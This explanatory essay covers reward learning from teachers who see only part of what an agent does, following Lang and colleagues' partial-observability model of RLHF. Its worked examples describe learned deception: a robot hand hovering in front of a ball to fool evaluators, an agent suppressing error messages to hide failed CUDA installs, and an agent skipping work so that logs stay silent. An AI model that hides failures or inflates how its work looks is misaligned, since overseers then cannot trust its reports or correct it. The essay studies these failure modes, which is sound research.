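# Learning what a teacher wants when the teacher sees only part of the situation

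## What does it mean to learn a goal from a teacher who sees only part of the situation?

Learning from human feedback gives a machine a goal without anyone having to write the goal down. A person (the teacher) compares two attempts at a task, demonstrates the task, or corrects an attempt in progress. The machine (the learner) works out which goal would best explain that feedback, then pursues that goal. Most of these methods assume that the teacher knows what happened, but often the teacher saw only part of it, such as a video from one angle or a final answer without the working behind it.

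OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (Amodei, Christiano and Ray, 2017) describes an early case in which a simulated robot hand was trained to grasp an object. Human evaluators watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it. In the retelling in Lang and Forré's *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), the object was a ball, and evaluators sometimes approved because they believed the hand held the ball when it was merely in front of it. The OpenAI researchers solved the problem without changing what the evaluators wanted, by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth more easily.

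### From choices to a goal

A trajectory is the full sequence of states in one attempt by an agent. For the hand, it includes every position of the fingers and the ball. The return of a trajectory is a single number for how good it is. It is usually the sum of the rewards for each state, sometimes with later rewards discounted. If each moment with the ball in the grip has a reward of 1 and every other moment has a reward of 0, an attempt that holds the ball for three moments has an undiscounted return of 3. The intended objective, or true return function, scores each trajectory by how good it is for the teacher given what really happened. The learner has no direct access to this function and has to reconstruct it from feedback.

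Preference learning infers the teacher's goal from choices between alternatives. OpenAI's example is a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define. A simulated robot learned to do one from about 900 judgments by one evaluator, who spent less than an hour on them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the full method. Contractors compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to answer. A neural network fitted a reward function to the answers, and reinforcement learning then trained a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to score well on that function. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). By 2023 it had become the central method for fine-tuning large language models, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement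 Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the objective from a person's behaviour, assuming that the person is pursuing it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, illustrate this with a small grid that contains a goal and a rug. Someone demonstrates a route that goes around the rug and ends at the goal. The learner can then rule out every objective that rewards walking on the rug or penalises reaching the goal. If the person only compares two routes that both end at the goal, the learner finds out about the rug but not about the goal. Jeon and colleagues treat both kinds of feedback as choices from a set of options. A comparison is a choice between two options, while a demonstration is a choice among all the routes the person could have taken. A correction, such as pushing a robot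 arm off its path, is a choice among all the pushes the person could have given.

People do not always choose the better option, so the learner needs a model of their errors. The standard one is Boltzmann choice, in which better options win more often but not always. For two trajectories s and s′ it reads:

probability of choosing s over s′ = σ(β(G(s) − G(s′)))

G(s) and G(s′) are the returns of the two trajectories. The positive number β measures how reliably the teacher picks the better one. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If β is 1, a teacher comparing two grasps with equal returns picks each half the time. The teacher picks the better grasp 73% of the time when its return is one point higher, and 88% of the time when it is two points higher. If β is 5, a one-point difference raises the probability of picking the better grasp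 to 99%.

Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula by assuming only that a person's choices are, on average, close enough to the best. Among all choice patterns with a given average quality, Boltzmann choice is the most random, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. Christiano and colleagues add a 10% chance of a purely random answer, because people sometimes make mistakes no matter how obvious the right choice is.

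### What a full-information teacher's choices reveal

Suppose the teacher sees everything in the trajectory that bears on its value. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much of the objective a learner could then recover from unlimited feedback of several kinds. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, restate the result for Boltzmann comparisons between whole trajectories, where unlimited comparisons determine the return function up to an additive constant.

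Each difference in returns produces a different choice probability, so a learner can calculate G(s) − G(s′) exactly from the probability that the teacher prefers s to s′. Comparing every trajectory with one reference trajectory then determines all the returns up to a shared constant, the unknown return of the reference.

The leftover constant does not change which policy is best, because it shifts every return by the same amount. Different rewards for single states can also produce the same returns, and therefore the same best policy. The result assumes that the learner knows β. Without knowing β, the learner could recover the returns only up to a positive scale factor as well as a constant, but rescaling would not change the best policy either.

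The teacher's mistakes help the learner. Skalse and colleagues point out that a teacher who never errs reveals only the order of the trajectories, while a Boltzmann teacher also reveals how far apart they are. The distances matter whenever outcomes are uncertain. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 6 and 10, and a gamble gives the best or the worst with equal chance. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so the middle outcome is better. If the middle outcome is worth 4 instead, the gamble is better. A teacher who never errs would rank the three outcomes the same way in both cases. A Boltzmann teacher with β at 0.5 would prefer the middle outcome to the worst one about 95% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so a learner with enough comparisons could tell the cases apart.

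Nobody has unlimited comparisons, and Skalse and colleagues say that the result depends on the exact form of the noise, which real people are unlikely to match. Demonstrations also determine less of the reward function than comparisons do. This ambiguity is usually tolerable for a learner that only has to find the best policy in the same environment, but there is no guarantee for one that uses the inferred reward in an environment that works differently. The theorem is still a useful baseline because it shows that, with a full-information teacher and a correct model of the teacher's errors, enough data determines what the learner should do. The theorem does not cover a partial-information teacher, who sees only an observation of the trajectory and must guess the rest.

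### How a view can fall short

The robot hand is a case of hidden state because the hand's depth mattered and the evaluators couldn't see it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives an even simpler example, in which a judge reads only the final answer to a problem. Each of the ten possible answers has a valid solution and a flawed solution that lead to it, so no marking instructions for the answer alone, however long, can distinguish the two. Lang and colleagues give an everyday example, in which ChatGPT users rate replies without seeing the web pages the system read to produce them.

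A teacher may also have the whole record but too little time to read it. Casper and colleagues call this "effective partial observability", since an unread log might as well be hidden. A lack of skill is harder to fix. Lang and Forré give the example of a long mathematical proof, which an evaluator can have in full and still be unable to check. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and others in which people with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

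Casper and colleagues class partial observability as a tractable problem for RLHF and the difficulty of judging hard tasks as a fundamental one. "Tractable" seems optimistic, because thousands of lines of log have no fix as easy as adding white lines to make up for a missing depth cue. The two problems affect the learner in much the same way. Lang and Forré's model covers both, because in each the teacher scores what they believe the trajectory contains, which can differ from what it does contain.

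A teacher may also have to judge behavior before its consequences appear. The evaluators in Christiano and colleagues' study saw only a second or two of play, not what followed. On the Atari game Q*bert, training on real human feedback never got the system past the first level, and the researchers suspect that short clips of that game were confusing and hard to evaluate. There is little direct evidence on delayed consequences. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) includes a data set, FeedbackTrace, of cases in which a user objects to a consequential decision that an AI agent made earlier. However, the evidence for each case must come from the record before the complaint, so these are mostly problems that someone could have noticed sooner, rather than consequences that nobody could yet have seen.

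A teacher may also see the whole task but not what the learner has understood. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) asked 87 people online to teach a virtual character to sort objects into bins. Each person taught once without any sign of what the character had learned, and once with the character moving to the bin it expected before each example. Some characters began with a strong bias towards the nearest bin, and these learned better when the teacher could see their guesses. Others could never learn the task because they had no concept of shape, which the sorting rule required, but seeing their guesses gave teachers a more accurate idea of how little they had understood. The round without guesses always came first, so practice may explain some of the gain, although everyone had a trial run beforehand. Not seeing what the learner has understood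 affects which examples a teacher picks, but not what each example means, because each one still shows an object going into the right bin.

### The learner's view is a separate matter

Much research on "partial observability" concerns a learner that cannot see enough. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, list the possibilities for both teacher and learner. In their example, a person sees an obstacle and walks around it, and a robot that cannot detect the obstacle learns to make the same detour when nothing is in the way. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, also study a learner with a limited view. Their motivating case is a chatbot that receives a user's text and clicks but has no access to the user's beliefs or goals, so it must estimate them with an imperfect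 model. They prove a bound on the error in the learned reward. One part of the bound shrinks as preference comparisons accumulate, but another part depends on the quality of the model and does not shrink.

Recent robot experiments show why it matters whether the teacher or the learner sees less. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) describes human operators who could choose which robot arm to use from cues that the robot's cameras had not recorded. Robots that learned from these demonstrations picked the correct arm 50% of the time, which is chance. When the demonstrations included an active search for the target, the figure rose to 100%. *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations* (2026) reports a cruder remedy, in which operators saw only the live stream from the robot's onboard camera while providing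 20,000 demonstration samples. Every policy evaluated did substantially better than its counterpart trained on demonstrations from operators with a fuller view, even though the restricted operators may have made worse moves.

Narrowing the teacher's view helped because these robots copy actions, and a copied action is of little use to a robot that can't observe the cue that prompted it. But for a learner that tries to infer the teacher's goal, a narrower view means that more of the teacher's judgments are guesses.

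### Two meanings of one approval

Two evaluators could watch the original hand video, without the white lines, and give the same answers while wanting different things. One wants the hand to grip the ball and believes the hovering hand is doing so. The other is satisfied with any hand that hovers near the ball. Both prefer the hovering hand to one at the far side of the table, and neither can tell hovering from gripping on screen, so they will give the same answers, with the same frequencies, to every pair of clips from that camera. But the first evaluator approves of the hovering hand because of a mistaken belief about what it is doing, while the second approves of the hovering itself.

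This is the central problem in learning from a teacher who sees only part of the situation, and careful or honest teaching does not remove it. An evaluator can at most give honest feedback on their own best guess (*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, 2026). More comparisons of the same kind do not help either, because they only refine the learner's estimate of how often the evaluator prefers the hovering hand, and that frequency is the same for both evaluators.

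The difference is in what each evaluator believed, meaning the probabilities they gave to the trajectories that could have produced the video. Lang and Forré conclude that if a learner knew the first evaluator believed the ball was in the grip, it could attribute the approval to gripping and pursue that from then on.

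## How does a limited view change the feedback a teacher gives?

Lang and colleagues use a formula to predict which of two attempts a teacher with partial information will prefer, based on their belief about what happened. The formula keeps Boltzmann choice, but replaces the return, which this teacher can't know, with the return the teacher expects given what they saw.

### From an observation to a choice

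Suppose a robot has to clear toys off a floor. Putting them in their box is worth 10 to the teacher. Forcing them into a cupboard, where some break, is worth −10, and leaving them out is worth 0. The teacher can see the floor but not inside the box or the cupboard.

The model starts with an observation function, which specifies what the teacher sees in each state of the world. The teacher sees a clear floor whether the toys are in the box or in the cupboard, and sees toys on the floor if they were left out. In the general version, the observation can be partly random, as with an unreliable camera, so the function gives the probability of each observation.

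After seeing observation o, the teacher forms a belief B(s | o), the probability that trajectory s took place given o. Suppose this teacher trusts the robot and, on seeing a clear floor, assigns probability 0.9 to "boxed" and 0.1 to "cupboard". If there are toys on the floor, the teacher is certain which trajectory took place.

The belief gives an expected return, in which each possible trajectory counts in proportion to its probability:

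expected return of o = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s)

For the clear floor this is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. For the floor with toys on it, it is 0. The teacher then makes a Boltzmann choice between the two expected returns:

probability of choosing o over o′ = σ(β(expected return of o − expected return of o′))

Consider two teachers who want the same thing and are equally reliable, both with β = 0.1. The full-information teacher compares the true returns, −10 for "cupboard" and 0 for "left out", and prefers "cupboard" with probability σ(−1), or 27%. The partial-information teacher compares 8 with 0 and prefers "cupboard" with probability σ(0.8), or 69%.

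| Choice | Full-information teacher | Partial-information teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed over left out | 73% | 69% |
| Cupboard over left out | 27% | 69% |
| Boxed over cupboard | 88% | 50% |

The full-information teacher is a special case of the model, in which the belief always puts all its probability on what really happened.

Lang and colleagues call the value that a trajectory appears to have the observation return, G_obs(s). When each trajectory always produces the same observation, it is simply the expected return of that observation. When observations are partly random, it is an average over the observations the trajectory might produce. Here the observation return is 8 for both boxed toys and toys in the cupboard, and 0 for toys left out. The gap between appearance and truth can go either way, so there are two errors:

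overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

The teacher overestimates the cupboard by 18 points and underestimates the box by 2. Filan's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* includes a household example of overestimation from Emmons, one of the paper's authors. A child whose parents want the house clean sweeps the dirt under the couch, and the parents think the house is cleaner than it is.

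### Outcomes that look alike get the same rating

The last row of the table is the clearest sign of a limited view. The teacher chooses between the box and the cupboard at random, even though the difference between them matters more to the teacher than any other difference in the example.

Changing how the teacher chooses would not help. A cautious teacher might mark a clear floor down to 3 because of the small chance of broken toys, but would then have to mark the boxed toys down too. In one example, Lang and colleagues replace the Boltzmann formula with any choice probabilities that add up to 100% for the two options. The teacher still can't tell apart two outcomes that look the same, and no set of probabilities here leads standard RLHF to the best policy.

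A limited view distorts the rating of an outcome only when something that looks the same has a different value. In another example, an agent installs graphics drivers on a computer and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on graphics chips. The teacher reads only the log. The agent can suppress error messages, but if the installation succeeds, the log shows success either way, and both trajectories have a return of 11. The teacher's rating is therefore exactly right, even though the teacher cannot tell whether the agent was ready to hide a failure.

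### The same behaviour earns different ratings from different teachers

If the log shows that the drivers installed successfully and contains nothing about CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, which has a return of 1. Or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error, which has a return of −5 if the teacher's extra dislike of hiding subtracts 1 point. A teacher who thinks the two equally likely rates both at −2. If the agent fails and leaves the error in the log, the teacher rates it at its true return of −4. The teacher therefore tends to prefer the hidden failure to the open one, although the hidden failure is worse.

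More suspicion fixes that comparison. Once the teacher gives a hidden failure a probability above five in six, the silent log gets a lower rating than the open failure. At 90% suspicion, the silent log gets −4.4. But an agent that sensibly stopped after the drivers also gets −4.4, which is 5.4 points too low. No level of suspicion makes both ratings right, because the teacher must give two different outcomes the same rating.

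In the example with the toys, a teacher who gives "boxed" a probability of only 0.5 rates the clear floor at 0 and has no preference between a clear floor and a messy one. If the probability is 0.2, the teacher rates the clear floor at −6 and picks it 35% of the time instead of 69%, even though the robot has behaved the same way.

Lang and colleagues show how a perfectly rational teacher would arrive at such a belief. The teacher starts with a prior, the probabilities they give to the agent's possible policies before seeing anything, and updates it by Bayes' rule as observations come in. Suppose the teacher expects the robot to box the toys 45% of the time, force them into the cupboard 5% of the time and leave them out 50% of the time. A clear floor rules out the last possibility and leaves the other two at nine to one, which gives the 0.9 used above. The observation cannot change that ratio,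 because boxing the toys and forcing them into the cupboard both always produce a clear floor. On the most important question, which of those two things the robot did, the rating therefore reflects only the teacher's prior.

The model also allows the person's beliefs to be completely irrational. Filan points out to Emmons that, for the same robot behaviour, the errors depend on how badly the person forms beliefs. Emmons gives an extreme example in which a robot only opens the fridge and the person concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. The person's error is large even though the robot has hidden nothing.

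### Why this is not noise

A limited view can add a consistent error to the random mistakes that Boltzmann choice already allows for, and collecting more data does not remove it. In 1,000 comparisons of "cupboard" with "left out", the full-information teacher would pick the cupboard about 269 times, give or take about 14 by chance. The partial-information teacher would pick it about 690 times, with a similar spread. Over a million comparisons, chance would affect the percentages less, but the partial-information teacher would still pick the cupboard about 69% of the time, because this teacher makes the same misjudgment every time.

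Random error can weaken a teacher's preference but, unlike a false belief, cannot reverse it. Lowering β moves every preference towards 50% but never past it. A teacher with full information and any positive β picks the cupboard less than half the time, even if some answers are purely random. Random error therefore cannot explain a figure of 69%.

The learner can't recognize a reversal, though, because it doesn't know what the teacher wants. Other comparisons look ordinary. The share for "boxed" over "left out" falls only from 73% to 69%, which is exactly what a full-information teacher with a β of 0.08 would produce, so the learner can't tell from that comparison that the teacher is guessing.

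*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) points out that people often depart from good choices in systematic ways, because they have persistent false beliefs or biases. The paper's example of a bias is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

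### Demonstrations go wrong in their own ways

Someone who demonstrates a task also acts on beliefs, and Evans and colleagues model this with nearly the same formula. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(α × EU), where EU is the action's expected utility under the person's current belief and α has the same role as β. The main difference from comparisons is that the demonstrator acts within the situation, so each step can change what they see, and therefore what they believe and do next. The standard framework for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the actor sees signals of the state rather than the state itself.

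Most simply, people ignore what they haven't seen. A parent showing a robot how to tidy might walk past a toy behind the sofa. Someone who could see the toy and assumed the parent could too would think the parent wanted it left there.

People also take detours to see more of the situation. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), a student leaves an office to buy lunch from a food truck. The student walks past a Korean truck in the near parking spot and around a building until the far spot comes into view, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. The detour is pointless if the student only wanted Korean food, but it makes sense if the student likes Mexican food best and hoped to find the Mexican truck, which had not come that day. Suppose Mexican food is worth 10 to the student,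 Korean food is worth 6 and the extra walk takes away 1. The detour is then worth making whenever the chance of finding the Mexican truck is above 25%.

The robotics study *EgoReveal* (2026) reports the same habit on a smaller scale, finding that people who record first-person demonstrations shift their viewpoint when a target becomes hard to see. But a restricted view does not guarantee that demonstrators will search, since that also depends on what they already know. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, one group of operators had the same view as the robot but already knew where the target block was. They reached for it without searching first, and robots trained on their demonstrations chose the correct arm 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. The operators who did search first had been instructed to do so.

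Finally, a demonstrator can act efficiently on a false belief. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a person takes a long route to a vegetarian café, passing a noodle shop that is closed. The person may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open, in which case the route was a good plan that failed. Or they may have been avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route because they feared giving in to temptation.

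A demonstrator sometimes discovers a mistake partway through a demonstration. When the student sees the wrong truck and turns back, the change of course is evidence of what the student had believed. A teacher comparing pictures of clear floors sees nothing that would correct a mistaken belief, so the teacher's choices contain no similar evidence.

### How realistic is the model?

Nobody works out a probability for every possible trajectory. If each of 20 steps in a task could have failed without any sign in the log, there are more than a million possible trajectories. Lang and colleagues list among their limitations the assumptions that people assign probabilities to all of them and calculate expected returns. They suggest modelling beliefs about only the features that affect the value, such as whether the toys are in the box.

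This objection is weaker than it seems, because the formula predicts the teacher's choices and doesn't require the teacher to calculate anything. Any rating of a clear floor between −10 and 10 is the expected return under some level of trust. A teacher who rates it 8 on gut feeling gives the same rating as one who calculated it with a probability of 0.9. The drawback is that a single rating can almost never contradict the model. To test the model, researchers would need to measure teachers' beliefs separately, or change those beliefs, for example by telling teachers about the robot's record, and check whether the ratings change as the formula predicts.

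Lang and colleagues also accept that real people are not Boltzmann-rational, but they call the assumption optimistic because they expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad as the ones they derive. This is plausible for the confusion between situations that look alike to the teacher, which remains however the teacher chooses. It is less certain for the size of the errors, because a real teacher can open the cupboard or refuse to answer, and the model includes neither option.

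Teachers also often judge an attempt by where it seems to be heading. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) give the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly and receives a reward of −1 for each step. One clip shows a single step to the left, and the other shows two steps towards the treasure. The single step has the higher total reward, −1 against −2. But a person who believes that moving left leads to a dead end will prefer the two steps, while a person who believes that the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, will prefer the single step. Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a clip by the rewards in it plus the value the person expects to follow. They see support for this in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, where the learned reward functions reflected rewards that had not yet arrived. Lang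 and colleagues' model can account for expected future value by treating the future as another hidden part of the trajectory, so the teacher's belief has to include a forecast of what the robot will do next.

In one case, a limited view does no harm on average. Lang and colleagues prove that if the teacher knows the agent's exact policy and how the environment works, and reasons perfectly, then the policy's average observation return equals its average true return. Suppose the robot really does box the toys 90% of the time and force them into the cupboard the other 10%. The teacher rates every clear floor at 8. That is 2 points too low when the robot boxed the toys and 18 points too high when it forced them into the cupboard, so the errors cancel on average. The teacher could even give the right average rating without looking at the floor, just from knowing how often the robot does each.

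The proof concerns averages over a policy, so this teacher still can't tell a single boxed attempt from a single cupboard attempt. Lang and colleagues call the assumptions unrealistic, and training makes them harder to meet because it changes the policy. A teacher's trust of 0.9 might be exactly right at the start. If the robot then came to use the cupboard every time, the teacher would still rate each clear floor at 8, which would be 18 points too high.

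## What does a learner acquire if it assumes the teacher saw everything?

A naive learner interprets the teacher's feedback as if the teacher had seen everything. When the teacher prefers the cupboard to toys on the floor 69% of the time, this learner inverts the Boltzmann formula. The natural logarithm of the odds, 69% to 31%, is 0.8, and dividing by the β of 0.1 gives 8. The learner therefore concludes that forcing toys into the cupboard is worth 8 points more than leaving them out. It reaches the same figure for the box, because the teacher's answers are the same. The true figures are −10 for the cupboard and 10 for the box.

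The learner has recovered the observation return. Lang and colleagues prove that this happens in general, given unlimited comparisons, and their Proposition 4.1 states the consequence for training. Standard RLHF favours the policy π that maximises

J_obs(π) = average of G_obs(s) over the trajectories that π produces

while the teacher wants the policy that maximises J(π), the same average taken over the true returns G(s). In a post about the paper, Lang and colleagues explain that a policy does well on J by making good trajectories probable. It does well on J_obs by making the teacher believe that good trajectories are probable.

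The proof assumes that each trajectory always produces the same observation. If observations are partly random, the teacher's choice frequencies are averages over several possible views, and inverting the formula no longer gives exactly the observation return. The proof also assumes that the learner can assign any return to any trajectory. But many learners add up a reward for each state, and such a sum cannot always reproduce the observation return. Lang and colleagues set this complication aside for convenience and believe it doesn't change the basic picture.

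If two states look the same but differ in value, no reward based on appearances can favour the better one. One reader of the post, on the forum LessWrong, called this "somewhat trivial", and Lang agreed that even perfect knowledge of how the teacher rates every observation would not help. The resulting policy's behaviour is less obvious.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Suppose boxing the toys fails one time in ten and leaves them on the floor, while forcing them into the cupboard always clears the floor. The teacher still rates a clear floor 8 and a messy one 0.

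| Policy | True average, J | Apparent average, J_obs | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the box | 9 | 7.2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Use the cupboard | −10 | 8 | 18 | 0 |

Standard RLHF picks the cupboard because 8 is more than 7.2. Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy can go wrong like this, both relative to a reference policy π_ref. The last two columns show the average overestimation error, Ē⁺, and the average underestimation error, Ē⁻.

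Deceptive inflation: Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref)

Overjustification: Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref)

With the box as the reference, the cupboard policy is a case of deceptive inflation, because the teacher overestimates it more and it looks better. In overjustification, the agent corrects the teacher's unfairly low opinion of its work, but in a way that leaves the teacher worse off. Emmons gave Filan the example of a child cleaning the house who carries the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents will notice. The detour slows the cleaning and interrupts the parents while they watch television.

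The definition of "deceptive" doesn't require intent, though the word suggests it. Emmons told Filan that the team deliberately left the agent's reasoning out of the definition. A robot that starts using the cupboard through trial and error, and keeps using it because approval goes up, meets the definition even if it has no idea what the teacher believes. Lang and colleagues defend the word by arguing that the result for the person is the same with or without intent. The word is fair as a description of the outcome, but that gives no reason to expect the robot to look for new ways to mislead anyone.

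The choice of reference policy strongly affects which agents count as deceptive. Emmons pointed out that, without a sensible baseline, an agent that does nothing could count as deceptive for not reading out the phone book, since reading it would have left the person better informed. Lang and colleagues therefore use the truly best policy as the reference. Filan objected that the best policy might reveal a great deal that is hard to convey, so an ordinary agent that revealed less would count as deceptive. Emmons accepted that other baselines could be reasonable. The team had considered letting readers choose their own, but decided against it because the choice changes the definition's meaning so much.

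### Why at least one of them must occur

Lang and colleagues' main result on the naive learner, Theorem 4.5, assumes deterministic observations. If one policy is truly best (optimal for J but not for J_obs) and another only looks best (optimal for J_obs but not for J), the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the first.

The proof is short. The teacher can't both overestimate and underestimate the same trajectory, so E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) always equals G_obs(s) − G(s). Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

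Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

Moving from the box to the cupboard raises J_obs by 0.8 and lowers J by 19, so the right-hand side rises by 19.8. The left-hand side must rise by the same amount, so Ē⁺ must rise or Ē⁻ must fall. If Ē⁺ rises, the policy shows deceptive inflation, because J_obs has risen too. If Ē⁻ falls, the policy shows overjustification, because J has fallen.

The conditions exclude ties. If boxing never failed, both policies would have an apparent average of 8, and the learner would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

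*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem as an inequality. When a worse policy looks best, the evaluation error must have moved in its favour by at least the true return it loses. Here the error moves by 19.8 and the loss is 19.

The central step applies whenever one policy looks better than another but is worse, so it doesn't depend on RLHF. Emmons expects the same trade-off in any process that optimises for what a person believes about the world, and Filan suggested that it would appear even if people just picked whichever system looked best to them.

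An agent can learn to hide a problem it did not cause. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an attempt sometimes starts in a bad state. The agent can then pass through a valuable state, which would reveal the bad start, or go straight to the end, which leaves the teacher unsure how the attempt began. If the start was bad enough, standard RLHF favours going straight to the end, and the teacher loses the value of the state in between.

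When answers are either right or wrong and the teacher is always certain, the error Ē⁺ is the share of answers that are wrong but approved, and the error Ē⁻ is the share that are right but rejected. If training raises the approval rate without producing more right answers, the teacher must be approving more wrong answers or rejecting fewer right ones. Researchers can check which in experiments with language models.

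### Hiding a failed installation

In the CUDA example, the return is 1 for stopping after installing the drivers, 11 for a successful CUDA installation and −4 for a visible failure. A hidden failure has a return of −4 − r, where r is the teacher's extra dislike of hiding. An attempt succeeds with probability p, whether the agent uses ordinary logging or suppresses the error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the teacher assigns probability p_hide to a hidden failure and 1 − p_hide to the agent having stopped.

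When p = 0.5 and r = 1, ordinary logging is worth 3.5 on average, and the teacher values it correctly because the log shows what happened. Suppressing errors is worth only 3. But if p_hide is 0.5, the teacher rates a silent log at −2, compared with −4 for a visible error. Suppressing errors therefore appears to be worth 4.5, and the naive learner chooses it.

Suppression looks better than ordinary logging whenever the teacher rates silence above a visible failure, which is the case when

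p_hide < 5 / (5 + r)

The teacher's preference between a hidden and an open failure reverses at a threshold of suspicion, which is 5/6 when r is 1 and 1/2 when r is 5. The chance of success doesn't affect this threshold, because both kinds of attempt succeed equally often and look the same when they do. If p is above 1/3, CUDA is worth attempting, and a teacher whose suspicion exceeds the threshold gets the best policy, which is to attempt it with ordinary logging.

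If p is below one third, the agent should stop after the drivers, but the naive learner never does, however suspicious the teacher is. An attempt with errors suppressed produces either the same silent log as stopping or a visible success, so it always looks better than stopping. With a trusting teacher the agent hides its failures, while a suspicious teacher can lead it to overjustification. For example, with p at 0.1 and p_hide at 0.9, stopping looks worth −4.4 to the teacher but is actually worth 1, while an open attempt looks worth −2.5 and is. The agent therefore openly attempts an installation that fails nine times in ten, because a visible failure looks better to the teacher than a silent log.

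### Skipping the work, or logging too much of it

In Lang and colleagues' other example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and may add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Ordinary logging records only errors, so the teacher sees no message whether the agent installs NumPy successfully or skips it. Verbose logging also records success, but it produces long output that the teacher dislikes. Compared with skipping NumPy, a success with ordinary logging is worth 5, a success with verbose logging is worth 5 − r, where r is the penalty for the long output, and a failure is worth −1. When the teacher sees no message, it assigns probability p_default to a successful installation with ordinary logging.

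With p = 0.5 and r = 1 again, ordinary logging is best, at 2 points on average. Verbose logging is worth 1.5 and skipping is worth 0. A teacher with p_default at 0.9 rates silence at 4.5, and the agent can get that rating every time by skipping the installation. An honest attempt would sometimes produce a visible error, so it looks worse. A teacher with p_default at 0.1 rates silence at only 0.5, and the agent turns on verbose logging to get credit for its successes. The switch comes at

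p_default = (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5

which is 0.3 here. Above that the naive learner skips NumPy, and below it the learner chooses verbose logging. It never chooses ordinary logging, which produces either silence or an error, when skipping guarantees silence.

Lang and colleagues ran both examples with a simulated teacher and r set to 1. The naive learner made the predicted choice in all four settings, in each of ten training runs.

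| Task | Chance of success | Teacher's belief | Naive learner's choice | Best choice | True return, chosen and best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | p_hide = 0.5 | Suppress errors | Ordinary logging | 3 and 3.5 |
| CUDA | 10% | p_hide = 0.9 | Ordinary logging | Stop | −2.5 and 1 |
| NumPy | 50% | p_default = 0.9 | Skip | Ordinary logging | 0 and 2 |
| NumPy | 50% | p_default = 0.1 | Verbose logging | Ordinary logging | 1.5 and 2 |

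The returns for NumPy are measured relative to skipping its installation. Lang and colleagues class skipping as both deceptive inflation and overjustification. The overjustification label can fit badly, as it does here, because skipping proves nothing to the teacher. It lowers average underestimation only by leaving no successful installations to underrate. The cupboard policy meets the definition of overjustification for the same reason.

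They then kept p at 0.5 and varied the teacher's beliefs and the penalty r. For CUDA, the learner switched exactly where the formula predicts. For NumPy, it did so in all but four settings, where it chose verbose logging although the theory predicted skipping. The likely cause is that the simulated learner added up a reward for each state, so an error had to lower the total by the same amount with or without Python. To a trusting teacher, an error after Python lowers it more, because it rules out the quiet success that silence would have suggested. A learner that compromises between the two amounts subtracts too little for a failure after Python. This favours attempting the installation, as the learner did in all four mismatches.

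The simulations confirm the algebra but show little beyond that. The simulated teacher followed the formula exactly, and the learner received the teacher's exact choice probabilities for every pair of trajectories, neither of which happens in real training.

### Direct preference optimisation

Some methods train a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward function. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced. It starts from the policy that would be best if training rewarded good responses but penalised moving away from the starting model π₀:

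π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/λ)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, r(x, y) is the response's reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the difference in reward between two responses from how much more or less likely each has become than it was in the starting model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how DPO puts that difference into the Boltzmann formula and adjusts the model until it predicts the teacher's choices. DPO still uses a reward, but the reward is implicit in the model's probabilities.

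Lang and colleagues extend their argument to DPO through *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023), a more general method that also uses no separate reward function. It converges to a policy optimal for the implicit reward that best matches the teacher's preferences. If the teacher saw only part of what happened, that implicit reward is the observation return.

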